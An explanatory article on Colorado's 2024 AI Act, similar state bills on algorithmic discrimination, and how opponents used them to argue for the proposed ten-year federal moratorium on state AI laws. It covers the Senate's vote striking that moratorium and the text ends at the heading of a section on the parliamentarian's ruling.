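# How the Fight over Colorado-Style State AI Bills Fed the 2025 Push for Federal Preemption

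## What were the Colorado-style AI bills, and what is federal preemption?

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to put broad legal duties on private companies that use artificial intelligence to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Lawmakers in about a dozen other states introduced similar bills. Opponents argued that companies would soon have to follow a patchwork of differing state AI laws, and they asked Congress to override them. A proposed ten-year ban on enforcing such laws reached the Senate, which struck it 99–1 on July 1, 2025. The Trump administration revived the idea in its AI Action Plan later that month and in further measures, some of which named Colorado.

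The Colorado AI Act (Senate Bill 24-205) passed the legislature in four weeks. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Senate received the bill on April 10 and both chambers completed their votes on May 8, 41–22 in the House and 28–7 in the Senate. The National Law Review reported that Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations on May 17. The act gave companies until February 1, 2026 to comply, but the legislature later delayed it and then replaced it in 2026, so its requirements never took effect.

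### How the Colorado AI Act worked

Suppose a Denver employer with 400 staff buys résumé-screening software. The software scores each application, and a recruiter considers both the score and the résumé when choosing whom to interview.

The employer would first have had to work out whether the screener was a high-risk AI system. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined this as a system that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a person got education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Hiring plainly qualifies. A substantial factor was an AI output that assisted in the decision and could alter its outcome, and the screener's score does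 both. The screener would have counted even if the recruiter had the last word, because the definition also covered any AI recommendation that served as "a basis" for the decision. A program that only filed applications by date would probably have been exempt as a "narrow procedural task".

The developer of a high-risk system (here the software vendor) and its deployer (here the employer) each owed a duty of reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact on the basis of age, race, sex, disability and other protected traits. Because the definition included impact, discrimination could have been unintentional. For example, a screener that marks down gaps in a work history may turn away more women than men without anyone having meant it to, and that could have counted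 as algorithmic discrimination if the law already forbade that kind of disparity.

"Reasonable care" is vague, so the Act presumed that a company had taken it if the company had completed the specific tasks the Act set out. In court, the attorney general would have to show otherwise. In practice, complying with the law therefore mostly meant completing those tasks.

The vendor had to give the employer documentation on the tool's foreseeable uses and known misuses, the type of data used to train it, its limitations, how the vendor had tested it for discrimination, and how a person should monitor it. The vendor also had to publish a summary of its high-risk products. If the vendor learned that the tool had probably discriminated, it had ninety days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of. It could withhold trade secrets.

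The employer's list was longer:

- It had to run a written risk management program, reasonable in light of a recognized standard such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- It had to complete an impact assessment every year, and again within ninety days of a substantial modification. This document covered the screener's purpose, its discrimination risks and the steps taken against them, the data going in and the outputs coming out, performance metrics, and monitoring after launch.
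- Before the decision, it had to tell each applicant that an AI system would play a part, what the system was for, and whom to contact.
- After a rejection, it owed the applicant the principal reasons, including how far the tool had contributed and what data it had used. The applicant could correct wrong data and appeal, to a human being where that was technically feasible.
- It had to check every year that the screener was not discriminating, and report any discrimination it found to the attorney general within ninety days.

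Deployers with fewer than fifty full-time employees could skip the risk program and the impact assessment if they met certain conditions, including not training the tool on their own data. They still had to use reasonable care and give applicants the required notices.

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. The Colorado General Assembly made a violation a deceptive trade practice but gave individuals no right to sue under it, so a rejected applicant would have had to rely on older discrimination law, which the Act did not change. A company had a defense if it had found and fixed the problem itself and otherwise followed the NIST framework or an equivalent. Banks and insurers already under comparable supervision counted as compliant.

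### The lawmakers behind the bills

The state bills resembled one another largely because their sponsors had been meeting. Pluribus News reported that James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, planned a multistate group in May 2023, and that more than 60 lawmakers began meeting that September. By October 2024, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) was convening over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states as the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. The forum is a Washington think tank funded mostly by the private sector.

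Maroney chaired the Working Group's eleven-member steering committee. Its members included Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado senator who sponsored the Colorado AI Act; Delegate Michelle Maldonado of Virginia; Senator Katie Fry Hester of Maryland; and Senator Kristen Gonzalez of New York, all Democrats. Three Republicans also served on it: Giovanni Capriglione of Texas, Shelley Hughes of Alaska and Fiona McFarland of Florida. The remaining members were two Minnesota representatives and an official of California's privacy agency. Some sessions were open to outside experts and others only to lawmakers and staff. The Working Group also heard from industry, including the *Testimony of Bethany Abbate* (2025), given for the Software & Information Industry Association on January 27, 2025.

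In December 2024 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published an open letter from 62 of these legislators in 32 states. They did not expect Congress to act. They shared three beliefs: AI policy should rest on strong data privacy laws, people have a right to know when AI is making a consequential decision about them, and important systems need human oversight. They promised draft model bills by early January, but wrote that legislation might differ from state to state and that no member was endorsing another's model.

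The Working Group sought common ground but had no means of securing uniformity. Jules Polonetsky, who heads the Future of Privacy Forum, described its purpose as mitigating "a potential patchwork of conflicting and discordant AI laws". He wrote this in February 2025, while withdrawing the think tank from the group after public attacks on its role. His wording may have been chosen to answer those attacks, but the phrase "consistent protections" had already appeared in the October 2024 announcement. The group's convener therefore shared its opponents' concern about conflicting laws.

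### Where the bills differed

For the 2025 sessions, Maroney introduced SB 2 in Connecticut, Maldonado HB 2094 in Virginia and Capriglione HB 1709 in Texas. Legislators in Maryland, Nebraska, New Mexico and New York, among other states, had their own versions. Most kept Colorado's categories of developers, deployers and high-risk systems. They differed on how large a role the AI had to play in a decision to be covered.

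Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), in *U.S. State AI Legislation*, called this the most debated question for state lawmakers. Businesses feared that a low threshold would catch calculators and scheduling software. Civil rights groups feared that a high one would let a company escape by having a human rubber-stamp the machine's choice. "Substantial factor", which first appeared in Connecticut's 2024 bill, was a compromise that satisfied neither side. The states then gave the phrase different meanings, as a comparison of Colorado's Act with the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) and the first version of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* makes clear:

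| | Colorado SB 24-205 | Virginia HB 2094 | Texas HB 1709, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI output is a "substantial factor" | It assists in the decision and is capable of altering the outcome | It is capable of altering the outcome and is the "principal basis", meaning that no human reviews it or gives it meaningful consideration | The decision-maker considers it, it is likely to alter the outcome, and it weighs more than any other factor |
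| Who counts as a consumer | Any resident | A resident, but not one acting in a "commercial or employment context" | Same exclusion as in Virginia |
| Smaller firms | Under 50 full-time employees: lighter duties, on conditions | No exemption by size | No duties for small businesses as the US Small Business Administration defines them |

Each state would treat the same résumé screener differently. Colorado's Act covers it, but Virginia's bill does not if the recruiter gives real thought to each score. In Texas, coverage depends on whether the score outweighs everything else in the file, which an employer might struggle to determine. The 400-person employer might also be a "small business" in Texas, since the federal size limits vary by industry. Both Virginia and Texas listed employment among their consequential decisions but excluded people acting in an employment context, so it is unclear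 whether job applicants had any protection.

Virginia's definition was also limited to systems "specifically intended" for consequential decisions. The law firm Alston & Bird pointed out that this could exclude a tool its developer had not meant for such decisions, even if a deployer used it for them. An employer that ranked résumés with a general-purpose chatbot would have faced duties in Colorado but possibly none in Virginia.

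Other provisions hardly differed. Virginia, like Colorado, left enforcement to its attorney general and ruled out private lawsuits. Colorado and Texas listed the contents of an impact assessment in nearly identical words, except that Texas added cybersecurity. All three texts let a company reuse an assessment written for another law if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect to the one required. This overlap somewhat weakens the complaint that a patchwork of state laws multiplies paperwork, but a company still has to find out, state by state, whether the law applies to its software.

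Colorado-style bills concern ordinary businesses and the software they use to judge people, while frontier safety bills, such as California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, concern the developers of the most capable AI models and the risk of catastrophe. Fortune (2025) drew this contrast between SB 1047 and HB 1709.

### What became of the bills by mid-2025

Virginia came closest to following Colorado. Its legislature passed HB 2094, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24, 2025, and according to Plural Policy (2025) the House sustained the veto on April 2. The Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* called the bill's framework "burdensome". The National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) listed objections including nearly $30 million in compliance costs for developers and the effect on startups. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a consumer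 privacy group, also criticized the bill, arguing in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that loopholes would have left it almost meaningless.

In Texas, Capriglione abandoned most of the Colorado model. HB 1709 died, and its replacement, HB 149, kept the name but had no high-risk category and no impact assessments for businesses. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) bans developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. The screener that marks down career gaps would not violate this ban unless someone had meant it to exclude women. Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on June 22, effective January 1, 2026.

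Connecticut's SB 2 passed the state Senate in May and died when the session ended in June without a House vote.

Colorado meanwhile tried to soften its own law. Rodriguez's amendment bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), would have removed the duty of reasonable care, tied algorithmic discrimination to violations of existing anti-discrimination law, exempted employers below a certain size that used AI only for hiring, and delayed enforcement until January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists witnesses from the Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce against the bill, others who wanted amendments, and none in favor. On May 5, about a week after the bill was introduced, the committee shelved it 5–2 on Rodriguez's own motion. Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic AI Law Survives Without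 Delay So Far* (2025) reports that House Democrats made a last attempt to postpone the Act on May 6, which also failed.

When the Senate voted on the moratorium, only one Colorado-style law had been enacted, and it had not yet taken effect. Opponents of such laws could still fairly warn of a patchwork, because the failed bills might return in the next session and states were passing many other kinds of AI laws.

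### Preemption and moratorium

Federal preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can override state rules wherever it has the power to legislate, as it does over interstate commerce. It can also leave room for state rules. Federal law on job discrimination, for instance, sets a minimum and lets states protect more groups. States can also preempt local rules, as Texas did with HB 149, which "supersedes and preempts" any city or county rule on the use of AI systems. The opponents of state AI laws wanted Congress to override state rules in the same way.

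In this debate, a moratorium is a period in which states may not enforce their AI laws, whether or not a federal law replaces them. In his signing message for HB 149, Abbott described the one then before Congress as a ten-year ban on state enforcement that could cost states substantial federal funds if they disregarded it. He signed the bill anyway, but told state agencies to protect the funding if the ban became law.

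If Congress had replaced Colorado's rules with its own, the Denver employer would have followed one federal rule for résumé screeners everywhere. A bare moratorium would have suspended the Colorado duties without putting any AI-specific rule in their place. The employer would still have been subject to general laws such as the federal ban on job discrimination, and the state could have started enforcing its rules again once the moratorium ended. The complaint about a patchwork is that there are many rules where one would do, which is an argument for replacement. It supports a moratorium only if having no AI-specific rule for some years is better than having several, or if the pause would push Congress into writing one.

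## How did opponents turn these bills into a case for federal preemption?

One of the first calls for Congress to override Colorado-style laws came from the governor who signed one. Over the following year, critics of the bills built a broader argument on four premises:

- Many states will pass laws like Colorado's.
- The laws will conflict.
- Complying with them will cost more than they are worth, and small firms will suffer most.
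- Only Congress can solve the problem.

### Polis's letter

When Polis signed the Colorado AI Act on May 17, 2024, he objected in a letter to legislators that it covered the results of using AI "regardless of intent" and would create "a complex compliance regime" for developers and deployers. He also warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition. According to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, his administration had pressed Rodriguez to set up a task force instead.

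Polis wanted Congress to take over from the states the job of protecting consumers from AI discrimination. The Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law* quotes him as writing that this work was "better considered and applied by the federal government", so as to "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens on innovators". If Congress did not act, he wanted Colorado's legislature to amend the Act.

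That same month, *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted the letter under the heading "Polis Petitions for Preemption". It included Polis's words about compliance burdens but left out the half of the sentence about protecting consumers.

R Street also predicted copycat bills in other states, which was what the sponsors intended. The Sum & Substance reported that Rodriguez and Maroney had worked on identical bills in 2024 as a framework for other states or the federal government. Colorado went ahead alone after Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, threatened to veto his state's version.

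### From frontier models to résumé screeners

Other advocates of preemption first targeted a different kind of bill. In June 2024, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein argued in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* that Congress should override state laws on the development of AI models, above all California's SB 1047. Ball was then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, and Rozenshtein is a law professor at the University of Minnesota. They reasoned that companies offer a frontier model to the whole country, so California's rules would bind people who had no vote there. Ball also co-wrote a draft federal bill against such laws, presented in From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal*.

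Ball and Rozenshtein treated laws on the use of AI differently. They thought states could reasonably disagree about AI in job searches, for example, and that the country could learn from the states' experiments. Under their approach, Congress would have left Colorado's rules for the Denver employer largely alone.

By January 2025 Ball wanted Congress to go further. In *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States*, Ball (2025) expected Colorado-style bills to be the most numerous of the year's major AI proposals. If states kept passing them, he wrote, the federal government would have to "preempt these flawed bills with an approach of their own". He thought impact assessments might suit a bank's statistical model, which has one use. But ChatGPT has thousands of possible uses in a single business, and the bills would require paperwork for each one. A plumber might have to write an assessment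 before drafting invoices with a chatbot, since an invoice affects the terms of a service.

The plumber is a poor example for Colorado, where plumbing was not a covered service, though Ball noted that covered services varied by state. Companies also had to assess only uses that played a substantial part in a covered decision, so most of those thousands of uses would have needed no assessment. Ball's point is stronger for the developer of a general-purpose model, who cannot easily know which customers will use it to screen job applicants.

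The Working Group's supporters claimed that a common framework would reduce the differences between states. Ball replied that the bills still differed enough "to create their own regulatory patchwork". He was largely right, since Colorado's law could cover a résumé screener that Virginia's bill did not. But "conflicting", the word many opponents preferred, is too strong. Their examples were of terms that states defined differently, such as "substantial factor" and "deployer", not of one state requiring what another forbade. An employer could usually have avoided most of the patchwork by following the strictest state's rules everywhere, but that would have let one legislature set policy for the country, which is what Ball and Rozenshtein had feared from California.

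### What the laws would cost, and whether they were needed

In February 2025, Ball estimated the state bills' cost to companies in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He thought the bills were similar enough to the European Union's AI Act that estimates for the EU law could serve as a rough guide. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, had estimated that the EU law could increase a company's AI spending by as much as 17 percent, though 5 to 15 percent was more typical. Ball noted that the study predated ChatGPT and suspected that general-purpose models would push the costs higher.

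This is weak evidence about Colorado. The study estimated the cost of complying with an early proposal for the EU law, and its figures varied by company. For instance, CEPS (2021) explained that setting up a new quality management system might cost €193,000 to €330,000, but that only a company without an existing system would pay the full amount. Under the proposal, only providers of high-risk AI needed such a system, and the Colorado AI Act did not require one. The estimates therefore do not translate into a percentage of what Ball called "any corporate spending on AI".

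The Reason Foundation cites a much lower estimate, from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, of about $20,000 per company in the first year. Rinehart based it on the hours of work that a similar California rule would require of larger businesses. For a company that spends $10 million a year on AI, Ball's range implies $500,000 to $1.7 million. Complying with several states' rules would cost more than complying with one state's, but that alone hardly explains the difference. Nobody could check either estimate against experience in Colorado, because the Act's requirements never took effect.

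Opponents worried most about startups, which have no compliance departments. Colorado had partly addressed this concern by reducing the duties of small deployers, but not those of small developers. The concern is therefore more justified for a five-person company that sells a résumé screener than for one that buys it.

Ball expected only modest benefits from the bills. He cited a Washington Post survey that had found just eight false arrests caused by faulty facial recognition, although arrests were not among the decisions on Colorado's list. He conceded that some other research was damning, such as research on a hospital system that recommended less care for Black patients. But he argued that companies often catch such faults in testing and that existing civil rights and consumer protection law can deal with the rest. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, had made a similar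 case to Colorado's legislators, urging them to strengthen the state's civil rights law so that it protected people online and offline.

Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, note that under existing law, courts typically find liability only after discrimination has happened, and mainly against the employer or landlord. Suing the company that supplied the software is harder. Rejected applicants are also unlikely to sue anyone if they do not know that software scored them, which the notices Colorado required would have told them. Existing law is therefore a weaker alternative when nobody notices the discrimination.

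### The dispute over the Future of Privacy Forum

Ball also linked the bills to the Future of Privacy Forum. Around New Year 2025, he called it a progressive nonprofit "focused on importing EU-style technology law" in *Texas Plows Ahead*, a newsletter piece reprinted by the Foundation for American Innovation. On January 24, Adam Thierer, a technology policy fellow at R Street, challenged Polonetsky on social media about the forum's role. Polonetsky answered that it was a "neutral facilitator", according to the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*.

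Ball set out his evidence in the February essay, days after Vice President JD Vance had criticized European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Virginia's bill exempted four kinds of AI system, including those that perform "a narrow procedural task", in nearly the same words as the EU AI Act. Almost every legislator on the Working Group's steering committee had introduced a Colorado-style bill. The forum's staff had written articles supporting the bills, and legislators had publicly thanked them. Ball acknowledged that nearly all the big technology companies funded the forum, but he said he was not accusing them of supporting the bills and that it was impossible to say who had led the effort.

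The matching text is good evidence that someone borrowed from the EU law, but it does not show who did. The Future of Privacy Forum announced its withdrawal from the Working Group in a statement on February 25. In that statement, Polonetsky denied that the Forum worked to import European-style regulation and said he agreed with Vance that the European model would not suit the United States. He also denied any role in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had worked on with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank.

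Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, pursued the matter anyway. His April 7 letter to Polonetsky, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), was mainly about federal grants. The forum had announced two grants in February 2024 as support for President Biden's executive order on AI. Cruz wrote that the forum quietly retitled the announcement after President Trump rescinded the order. He questioned how far the grants had influenced the forum's work in the states and demanded names, lists of meetings and documents by April 21.

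Cruz discussed the Working Group at some length, and in a footnote he listed the Colorado AI Act, Virginia's HB 2094 and Texas's HB 1709 among the "state AI laws developed with FPF's assistance", although only Colorado's had become law. His Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, went further and called the forum "a key player" in creating the Texas bill. Polonetsky had denied this six weeks earlier, and Cruz offered no evidence for it in either document.

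Cruz's letter is the clearest documented link between the fight in the states and a leader of the federal push. It shows that before the moratorium appeared, he knew about the Colorado-style bills, objected to them and had adopted the charge that they were European imports. He would soon champion the moratorium in the Senate, but he did not ask for preemption in the letter, so it is only indirect evidence of why he later wanted it.

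### What the bill counts show

OpenAI made its own request to the White House on March 13, 2025, in comments on the planned AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, complained of "781 and counting" state AI bills and wrote that some state proposals followed the EU's example. He proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would work with the federal government on security in return for relief from state rules. But the only preemption he specified was from state rules on "frontier model security", which were the subject of only a small fraction of the bills he cited, and his example was SB 1047. Preempting those rules would not have freed the Denver employer from the Colorado AI Act.

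By May 9, the count of AI bills had grown to a thousand since January, or almost eight a day, according to *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025). The total shows that legislators were unusually interested in AI, but it is a poor measure of how much regulation companies faced.

*Mythbusting the supposed 1,000 AI state bills*, by former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, found that roughly 40 percent of the bills did not really seem to be about AI. Of those that were, roughly 90 percent imposed no specific requirements on AI developers. About 80 percent of state bills never become law. If bills with developer requirements fail at that same rate, a thousand bills would produce about a dozen laws that impose duties on developers. This estimate leaves out laws that burden only deployers, so it understates what a business that merely uses AI might face. Still, according to the Consumer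 Federation of America (2025), Ball himself thought that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation.

Later tallies depend heavily on what one counts. *More than 1000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports that 38 states enacted roughly 100 AI laws in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, and found 210. Of these, governors had signed eleven that directly affected the private sector, and nine more were awaiting action.

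In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins found that no other state had followed Colorado and that the feared chaos of conflicting rules "has not materialized". Opponents had assumed that many states would pass laws like Colorado's. In February, Ball wrote that more than a dozen states were "implementing" laws like the EU's, but his own list had ten states besides Colorado. All ten were still considering proposals, and Iowa's did not yet have a bill number.

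That shows opponents could win in the states without help from Congress, but it does not prove the fear was unreasonable in January. In Virginia, only the governor's veto stopped the bill, and opponents' campaigning may have caused some of the failures. Thierer welcomed the developments in Virginia and Texas on March 25 as signs of a "more positive, pro-innovation direction in the states", and nine days later he asked Congress to intervene.

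### One federal rule or a pause?

In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, filed with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Thierer (2025) wrote that Congress would ideally preempt state rules that obstruct interstate commerce in AI. He doubted that it could agree on a national framework, so he suggested a "learning period moratorium". For a limited time, neither Congress nor the states would add certain kinds of AI regulation, while existing general laws would still apply. He cited the 1998 moratorium on certain internet taxes as a precedent. He wrote that the pause should cover frontier safety bills "at a minimum", and that Congress "should also consider" including laws like Colorado's.

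Frazier and Thierer brought the argument together in the legal publication Lawfare on May 9. They singled out state frontier safety bills and algorithmic discrimination bills as especially harmful. They named the Working Group as the coordinator of the discrimination bills and Colorado as the state that had already acted. They would accept either express preemption with a national standard or a moratorium on new rules. Two days later, according to the Center for American Progress's 2025 article *The House Is Close To Passing a Moratorium*, the House committee released a moratorium that also covered existing laws.

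By then, opponents regularly cited Polis to support the argument. Both the April filing and the Lawfare article quote him as warning that a patchwork of state laws would create "a complex compliance regime". In his letter, he had used that phrase about Colorado's own Act. Applying it to a patchwork makes the letter sound more like an argument about differences between states, when much of it was a complaint about one state's law.

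The opponents did not agree on what Congress should do. In March, Ball told The Verge that OpenAI's preemption proposal "confuses me a little bit" (Nguyen, 2025, *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*). Nguyen added that the proposal contained no national framework to replace the state laws. That objection is consistent with Ball's call in January for a federal "approach", though he did not state it in the words she quoted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in May that he wanted "one federal framework that is light-touch".

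Ball later accepted a pause as part of a larger package. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, written after he had left a post in the Trump administration, he proposed permanent federal transparency rules for large AI developers. His proposal would also bar states for three years from passing new laws that regulate AI developers on algorithmic discrimination and certain other subjects. States could still regulate how professionals and schools use AI. The following year, Ball told Axios that he would lead a new policy team at OpenAI (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

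Critics of preemption disputed that Congress was the right body to act. Hester, a Maryland state senator on the Working Group's steering committee, and Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, replied in Lawfare that states were "the only actors currently positioned to lead". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, noted that Congress had passed hardly any AI legislation and was offering no substitute for the state laws it would block. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress has preempted state laws on new technologies, it has usually replaced them with a federal rule.

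They also doubted that preemption was urgent. When Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, Congress overrode the law less than a month after it took effect. By that standard, Congress could have waited to see whether other states followed Colorado. Ball thought waiting would make preemption harder, because members of Congress would be reluctant to strike down laws that their own states had passed. In 2024, Ball and Rozenshtein had also argued that AI companies commit money years in advance, so even a law that Congress later overrides can change what they build. That argument is more persuasive for frontier models, which cost enormous sums to develop, than for résumé screeners.

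## What would the ten-year moratorium have done, and why did the Senate strike it 99–1?

The House passed the moratorium on May 22, 2025, as part of the budget package that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have stopped Colorado from enforcing its AI Act for ten years. It would also have blocked many laws very different from Colorado's, some of them from Republican states, and those laws probably did more than Colorado's to turn the Senate against it.

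### What the House text banned

Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* would have barred state and local governments, for ten years after the bill became law, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed AI laws, but Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wrote in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that they were unlikely to adopt laws they could not enforce.

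"Automated decision system" was the broadest of the three terms. It meant a process based on AI, machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that "issues a simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, to "materially influence or replace human decision making". Both a résumé screener and an ordinary credit-scoring formula fit this definition.

The moratorium had two exceptions. States could still enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty. The House added this exception shortly before the vote, along with the words about interstate commerce, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The other exception was for laws that promoted AI, for instance by removing legal obstacles or speeding up permits. Such a law could impose requirements on AI only if federal law imposed them too, or if a general law applied them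 equally to other systems that did the same job.

Supporters described this second exception as broader. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led the House's AI task force, told critics to "read the freaking bill" and said states could enforce any law that did not specifically target AI. In *Policy analysis*, written for the IAPP about the first committee draft, Zweifel-Keegan also thought the ban would spare technology-neutral laws.

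The wording that passed was less reassuring, because a law had to meet all of the exception's conditions, and one was that its primary purpose and effect be to remove obstacles to AI or streamline procedures for it. A civil rights statute has no such purpose, but it would probably have survived anyway, because a general ban on job discrimination is hard to describe as a law regulating AI systems. Still, a company sued for discrimination over its software could have argued that the ban did regulate them.

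### Two laws under the ban

The Colorado AI Act would have had no such defense. It singled out high-risk AI systems and required documentation, impact assessments and notices that an employer sorting résumés by hand did not have to produce. Federal law imposed no equivalent duties. The criminal exception would not have applied either, because a violation was a deceptive trade practice, not a crime. If the moratorium had become law with the rest of the package on July 4, 2025, the state's attorney general could not have enforced the Act until July 2035, and the Denver employer could have skipped its impact assessments without penalty.

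Montana's law on election deepfakes covers AI-altered media distributed without a disclosure within 60 days of an election. A candidate or party can sue to stop the distribution and collect damages, and the state's elections regulator can impose civil penalties. Cantwell concluded that the moratorium would have blocked this law as well, since it carried no criminal penalty. If Montana had made the same conduct a crime, it could have kept prosecuting it. The law also singles out AI by name, which weakens the argument that Montana was regulating what campaigns publish and not AI systems.

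Cantwell also listed the privacy laws of 17 states, including Texas, Tennessee and Kentucky, that let people opt out of automated profiling. She was less sure about Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices from imitation. States could also have lost the power to enforce their rules on which AI products their agencies bought. Techdirt's *The House GOP Quietly Slipped In An AI Law* (2025) argued that the moratorium's definition of automated decision systems would accidentally cover the child-protection laws that Republicans favored.

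### Colorado at the May 21 hearing

The day before the House vote, a subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation. The full Energy and Commerce Committee had already approved the moratorium, but the hearing shows how members and witnesses defended it. Colorado comes up repeatedly in the transcript, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), mostly in remarks by supporters of the moratorium.

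Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce testified that Colorado, California, Texas and Virginia had introduced regulations that "echo Europe's approach". By then Virginia's governor had vetoed the state's bill, and the sponsor of the Texas bill had abandoned most of the Colorado model.

Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research center, replied that the comparison between Colorado's law and the EU's was "not grounded in fact". She described Colorado's requirements as basic disclosures and impact assessments: "This isn't radical stuff, it is the stuff of common sense." Her denial was too sweeping, because Colorado's law shared some wording with the EU's. But it left out some of the EU's more expensive requirements.

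Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who had voted against the Act as a state legislator, asked Heather what a patchwork of contradictory state laws would cost. Heather cited an estimate of €330,000 for complying with one element of the EU law. That matches the Centre for European Policy Studies' highest estimate for a quality management system, which Colorado's law did not require. Heather acknowledged that there was no good data on the cost of complying with Colorado's law.

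The committee chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, asked why governors were pushing back against AI laws in their own states. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute cited Polis, who had signed Colorado's law, failed to get it fixed and now wanted a moratorium. Evans read out three of Polis's criticisms before saying who had made them.

Polis had endorsed a federal moratorium by May 13, about a week after the last attempt to delay Colorado's Act failed. Thierer's written testimony, *Adam Thierer Testimony* (2025), cites the endorsement alongside Polis's earlier call for a "cohesive federal approach". Polis favored a pause of several years, citing much the same concerns as when he signed the Act: its complexity and the threat of a patchwork of state laws. A pause would also have spared Colorado from having to repair the Act before February 2026. But in 2024 he had wanted the federal government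 to take over consumer protection, and the House text did not assign it that role. His endorsement therefore supports a temporary pause followed by a federal law better than it supports ten years without one.

Nobody at the hearing named the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, although Cruz had written about it at length six weeks earlier. When Obernolte explained why the moratorium was urgent, he pointed to the more than one thousand AI bills in state legislatures. He did not mention Colorado. He also said that "no one wants this to be 10 years" and that he would prefer months. He said the long period was meant to bring everyone to the negotiating table.

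None of the Democratic members mentioned Colorado's law by name either. Kathy Castor and Darren Soto of Florida spoke about a 14-year-old from their state who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. Others raised deepfakes, privacy and facial recognition. Kevin Mullin of California came closest to defending Colorado's approach when he said people should know if AI is making a decision about their loan or job interview.

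Some Democrats accepted part of the supporters' argument. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed that a patchwork "is not good for innovation, for business, or consumers", but objected that a ban would give Congress another reason to delay. Kim Schrier of Washington wanted Congress to pass national protections first and deal with preemption afterwards.

### Why a ban on state laws was in a budget bill

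Supporters put the moratorium in a reconciliation bill, which carries out instructions in a congressional budget, because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. Most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. The Byrd rule bars "extraneous" matter from reconciliation bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025). This includes provisions with no effect on the budget and, as Zweifel-Keegan noted, those whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to a policy change.

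Any senator can object to a provision on these grounds. The presiding officer then makes a ruling based on advice from the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan expert on procedure. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025).

The House had tried to give the moratorium a budgetary purpose by pairing it with $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. Obernolte argued that it would be "nonsensical" to spend that money while state laws interfered with the modernization. The connection was weak, since Colorado's rules on notifying job applicants, for example, would have had little effect on what software the department could buy.

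Cruz's committee released a different version on June 5. It made the ten-year ban a condition of federal money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which helps states extend internet service. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explained that the House's outright ban would probably have violated the Byrd rule. Under the committee's version, Colorado would have had to choose between enforcing its AI Act and taking the money.

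That choice would be harder the more money a state stood to lose. BEAD was a $42.45 billion program, and the bill would add $500 million. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new money, but Democrats thought it could apply to the whole program. Divided equally among fifty states, the new money would come to $10 million each and the whole program to about $850 million. A state might give up $10 million to keep its AI laws, but few could easily refuse $850 million.

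### What the parliamentarian ruled

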